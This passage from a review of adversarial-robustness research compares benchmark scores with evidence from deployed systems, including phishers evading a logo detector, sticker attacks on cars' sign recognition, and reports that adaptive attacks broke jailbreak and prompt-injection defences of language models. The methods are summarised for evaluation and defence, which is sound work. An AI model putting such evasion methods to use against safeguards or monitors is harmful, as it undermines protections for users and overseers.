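The answer is right, and it gets 25 out of 100 under F1 but full marks under inclusion match. Other invented answers show that neither rule is reliable for free text:

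| Answer | Correct? | F1 | Inclusion match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Corzine | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Corzine | Yes | 67 | 0 |
| The full sentence about Jon Corzine | Yes | 25 | 100 |
| It was David Rubenstein, not Jon Corzine | No | 44 | 100 |

F1 scores the wrong answer in the last row higher than the correct full sentence. Inclusion match gives both full marks and rejects the answer that contains only the surname.

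The scoring rule can also create or hide a loss of robustness. If an edited passage leads a model to write a full sentence instead of a name, F1 drops from 100 to 25 but inclusion match does not change. The losses of the older models and the language models in Wu and colleagues' study are therefore not strictly comparable. For unanswerable questions, the researchers recognised abstentions by a list of phrases such as "unanswerable" and "it is not possible", so a model that declined using different wording would get no credit.

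Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made small spacing changes to prompts, such as an extra space after "Answer:", and accepted only exact matches. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the accuracy of Gemma 3 1B fell from 43.0% to zero. It returned to over 40% when they told the model which answers were allowed and restricted its output to them. The model could evidently still choose the right option, and most of the measured drop came from the form of its answers.

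### What researchers perturb now

Wu and colleagues' study is the fullest recent test of language models on altered SQuAD passages, but the newest OpenAI model it tests is a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Studies of later models mostly use other datasets, commonly MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects), its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and GSM8K (school maths problems). *LANTERN* (2026), for example, adds spelling mistakes to MMLU and MMLU-Pro, so one question begins "Which ov thr following fallacies".

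*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) altered prompts from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Random changes lowered accuracy in all seven models tested, though one of the drops was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell by 6.9% for GPT-5-nano and 22.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash relative to the unaltered prompts. All seven models were small or inexpensive, so these figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

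An option letter or a final number is easier to score than a free-text answer about a passage. But most of these questions come without a passage, so researchers testing for distraction must add irrelevant text themselves. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) adds increasing amounts of padding and keeps an altered problem only if its numbers and correct answer are unchanged.

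Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, put irrelevant text into partly worked solutions to GSM8K problems and had 13 models finish them. The models ranged from Ministral 3B to GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The extra text lowered accuracy by only 0 to 6%, even for the smallest models. A wrong calculation in the same place lowered small models' accuracy by 50 to 60%.

This does not mean that distractors have stopped working. AddSent adds a false answer to the passage, whereas Aravindan and Kejriwal left the correct reasoning in place and added remarks around it. In their published example, the problem asks for Rachel's age, and one added remark gives the correct answer, 19. They also used only 100 problems for each kind of change, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

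Switching to MMLU or GSM8K does not solve the problem of memorised answers, because those datasets are public too. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, argue that fixed test sets cannot keep up with new models, and propose a platform that continually generates new test cases and varies their wording. Fresh questions are harder to memorise, but researchers who use them lose the direct comparison with earlier results that has kept SQuAD in use.

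## Evidence from deployed systems

A robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 describes a single model under attack by someone who knows its parameters and can change its pixels directly. A developer who wants to infer from such a score how well a product will withstand attack has to assume that:

- the product receives similar inputs
- its attackers have similar access to the model
- they make similar changes to the inputs
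- the model alone determines what the product does
- all errors are equally costly, as they are in the benchmark's score

Studies of real systems give reasons to doubt each of these assumptions, although a few attacks from the laboratory have worked on products.

### Inputs and access

Security researchers test mostly on images, even though many attackers have other targets. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used image data and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers have an obvious motive. For their experiments, 80% of the papers relied on benchmarks, and 20% included a real system.

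In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI to find out what access outsiders have in practice. They recruited unpaid respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities for AI professionals, and each respondent answered for one project. About three quarters of the respondents' companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe, and just over half of the respondents had models in production.

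Only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders could both see the model and send it inputs, as a white-box attack such as PGD requires. Another 34.6% let outsiders send inputs without seeing the model, so a black-box attack was possible. Such attacks often need many queries, and Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries respondents allowed with the number eleven published attacks needed.

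| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too powerful an attacker. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where queries are unlimited. About 24% of respondents allow at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for ten of the eleven attacks. The survey is also from 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it may understate how many AI products the public can query today.

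Grosse and colleagues found that real datasets often have fewer values per example than those used in security research, so benchmark images as small as MNIST's, with 784 values each, are not unrealistically small for many products. However, many of these products don't process images.

### What practitioners worry about

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and others at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations about such attacks, although in some places one person did both jobs. They chose organisations with fairly mature machine-learning projects and included no startups. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity companies, and most were based in the United States or Europe.

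Asked which attack would harm them most, ten respondents chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Six chose model stealing, two chose adversarial examples, and nobody chose adversarial examples made from physical objects. (The published answers add up to 29, although there were only 28 organisations.) One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware, and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

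These answers reflect priorities and don't measure risk. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of such attacks, so some may have ranked them low because they knew little about them. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that physical attacks got no votes because none of the organisations made products such as cars or drones. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews with 72 participants, which similarly found that practitioners knew little about threats to their models because their employers put functionality before security.

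### How phishers get past a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for signs that real attackers use the methods from research papers. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

The researchers then examined the records of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to find company logos and login forms on web pages. In July 2022, it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages connected with the 40 most frequently imitated domains. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 screenshots until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 of these pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left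 out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several of these methods. None of the methods requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition programs for decades.

However, the sample could have missed successful attacks because it contained only pages that the detector was uncertain about. If a gradient-based attack had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the sample would have excluded that page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure how the attackers made the pages. In a 2023 conference talk, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

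Later evidence supports the same conclusion but does not settle the question. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients. It adds that outsiders can neither see the detector's gradients nor easily query it, and that the detector's measurements are too closely related for an attacker to change them freely. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accounts for the objection by also considering an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best.

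None of the phishing tricks resembles a change of at most 8/255 per pixel. Among the usual robustness tests, common corruptions come closest because they include blur. But a phisher can choose where and how strongly to blur, and removing a logo is neither a small change nor a corruption. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They similarly concluded that most relevant attackers could not make tiny changes to the pixels a model receives, and that those who could had no reason to limit themselves to tiny changes.

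An evasion contest in 2021 showed that the number of queries, a common measure of the effort an attack takes, can also mislead. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded on every page and detector, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team of two people relied on expert knowledge of web pages and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The third-place team was one person, who finished on day 12, and the fourth-place team probably automated most of its work. The winners used the fewest queries but spent far more working time than the third-place team.

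### Products with several layers of defence

A product's designers can also stop an attack before it reaches the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook blocks spam. An attacker who wants to post a forbidden image has to get past four layers:

1. One layer looks for automated activity, such as many requests in a short time.
2. Another checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. A third looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting much faster than normal users.
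4. The last examines the content itself, often with the kind of neural network that researchers attack in their papers.

The first layer blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on. Blocked attackers usually don't know which layer stopped them, so they learn little from the failure. If the first three layers stopped 90% of attempts, only 10% would get through, even with a content classifier whose robust accuracy was zero.

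More components can also create new weaknesses. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. In one example, a model that should have rejected invalid inputs passed them to later models that were not designed to handle them. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this. One model's robust accuracy can therefore understate or overstate the robustness of the product that contains it.

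Evtimov and colleagues also noticed that even attackers who knew all of a system's components and parameters rarely succeeded at the first attempt. They recommend that a system stop answering someone who has sent several suspicious inputs. On a benchmark, by contrast, a researcher can run PGD for as many steps as they like.

### Stickers on real traffic signs

Traffic-sign recognition is a common example of how adversarial images could cause physical harm. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four recent car models sold in the United States. All three use printed stickers to make a car overlook a sign. They were the only attacks of this kind whose developers had shown that they worked on recognition models other than the one used to create them.

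The researchers could not see the software in the cars, so they designed the stickers on two publicly available sign detectors. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, which made five functions to attack. Testing three attacks and two detectors on each function gave 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, in bright sunlight on the roof of a parking structure. The cars recognised every unaltered sign.

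Two of the 30 combinations worked all three times, both on the stop-sign function of the same car. The other 28 never worked. The table compares these results with those the original papers reported for laboratory models.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar laboratory models (original paper) | Combinations that worked on real cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
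| Average | 51.6% | 6.7% |

The laboratory results also did not predict which attack would do best on a car. FTE had by far the highest success rate on laboratory models, and its developers had reported success on a commercial car, but it failed in every combination. RP2 had the lowest success rate on those models, yet one version succeeded every time on one car. A product is therefore not necessarily safe from an attack that transfers poorly between laboratory models.

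Thirty combinations is a small sample, and Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public. Their versions did about as well as the originals in two cases and better in the third, so poor copies probably don't explain the failures. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems too high because it counts all cars from five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

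### How a car's memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues think that a memory for signs explains much of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. These cars evidently store a detected sign with its position and discard it only after passing that position.

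To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work the whole time that the sign is in view. Suppose that the car has m opportunities to recognise the sign and that an attack succeeds at each one with probability x. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of hiding a real sign is

$$P_{\text{hide}}=x^m$$

An attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-x)^m$$

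With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding a real sign succeeds 3.1% of the time and creating a false one 96.9% of the time. A laboratory test that averages over video frames would score both attacks at 50%.

The success of an attack also varies with distance. On the detector it was designed for, RP2 hid a stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, with an average of 56.8% over all distances. A car with a memory would probably recognise the sign as it came closer, and when Wang and colleagues accounted for this, the estimated success rate fell to 6.6%. For SIB it fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, and for FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%. These are white-box results, so memory can defeat an attack even if the attacker knows everything about the detector.

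The same feature makes false signs more dangerous. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version of SIB that creates false signs would succeed 64.2% of the time on unfamiliar laboratory models, compared with 12.4% for the version that hides signs. They did not test false signs on the real cars.

Their formula probably exaggerates the effect of memory, because successive views of a sign are not independent. A sticker that fools the detector in one frame is more likely to fool it in the next. Memory also cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six combinations the researchers tried on it, and the car that two attacks fooled had a memory. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the public ones for most stickers to work on both.

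### What a robust model has to save

Even when an attack would work, defending the model may cost more than it saves. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the cost of errors for an ordinary and a robust model. The ordinary model has accuracy A on normal inputs and gets every attacked input wrong. The robust model has accuracy A − z on both. If a share p of all inputs comes from attackers, an ordinary error costs c and a successful attack costs k times as much, the robust model is worthwhile when

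$$p\,k\,c\,(A-z) > (1-p)\,c\,z$$

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents on attacked inputs, and the right side is the harm it adds on normal ones. If all errors are equally harmful (k = 1), the condition becomes z < pA. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points, which means it must be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, an accuracy of about 86.3% is enough.

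The calculation assumes that the robust model does as well under attack as on normal inputs. This favours the robust model, because the 2024 record model for CIFAR-10 does 20 points worse under attack.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models, partly because training them is expensive and other safeguards are often cheaper. That conclusion depends on estimates of p and k, which no image benchmark can provide. For fraud detection, k could be very large, because a bank may recover the money from a mistaken loan but not from a fraudster who has moved it abroad. The share of attacks, p, can also change once criminals discover that a method works.

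### Weaknesses that did carry over

Some weaknesses found in the laboratory have also appeared in commercial services. In 2017, Nicolas Papernot and others attacked MNIST classifiers trained and hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They queried each service, trained a substitute model on its answers and created adversarial examples using the substitute. The services misclassified between 84% and 96% of these images. The attack worked without access to the services' models, although the inputs were still benchmark images.

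Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its printed signs consistently fooled one car under real driving conditions. The later tests on four cars suggest that such a result on one model is weak evidence about others.

Newer systems that process both images and text have had similar problems. In 2025, Zhaoyi Li and others reported success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, using images altered to make the models describe something else. The results show that large, commercially deployed models still had a weakness that researchers first studied in small image classifiers. OpenAI has since released newer models, which the study did not cover.

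### The case for worst-case tests

Defenders of small datasets can reply that they want to understand why models fail and how badly they could fail, not to predict what today's criminals will do. A white-box test is useful for this because an attacker who knows less cannot do more damage with the same permitted changes. If a model withstands every change of up to 8/255, it doesn't matter whether the attacker has its gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future, and Raff and colleagues accept that laboratory threat models have separate value for understanding what models can and cannot do.

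This argument holds only within the permitted changes, which do not include cropping a logo.

Testing methods have carried over better than scores. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the re-test by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, urged researchers to check for masked gradients when testing defences. Its broader lesson was that attacks must be adapted to the defence, and researchers have since applied this to language models. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others reported that they had broken twelve defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

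Some researchers have tried to make the small tests more like real conflicts. In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) argue that practitioners ignore white-box results because only insiders have white-box access, and because neither side in a standard test reacts to the other. Their program lets an attacker and a defender take turns and measures how many rounds pass before the attack succeeds. They tried it on a defender that answered each query with a randomly chosen model. The attacker generally won, and adversarial training only delayed the result slightly, because a change that fooled one model tended to fool the others. Time to failure is a more useful measure for a company that can block an attacker after a few attempts. But their first experiments still used CIFAR-10, PGD and a white-box attacker.

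### Standards and law

Official guidance treats adversarial examples as a real risk but does not use scores on small datasets to measure safety. In the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes the lack of reliable benchmarks as a general problem, because results from different papers are often not comparable. This supports more standardised testing, which is the purpose of leaderboards such as RobustBench, but does not imply that their scores apply to products.

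Grosse and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act calls for security assessments of AI systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, they must also include measures against inputs designed to make a model produce a mistake. Under the same article, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. The article specifies no dataset, perturbation budget or minimum score, and it applies to the whole system. A developer who cites robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would therefore still have to explain what it implies for the product's own inputs, attackers and safeguards.
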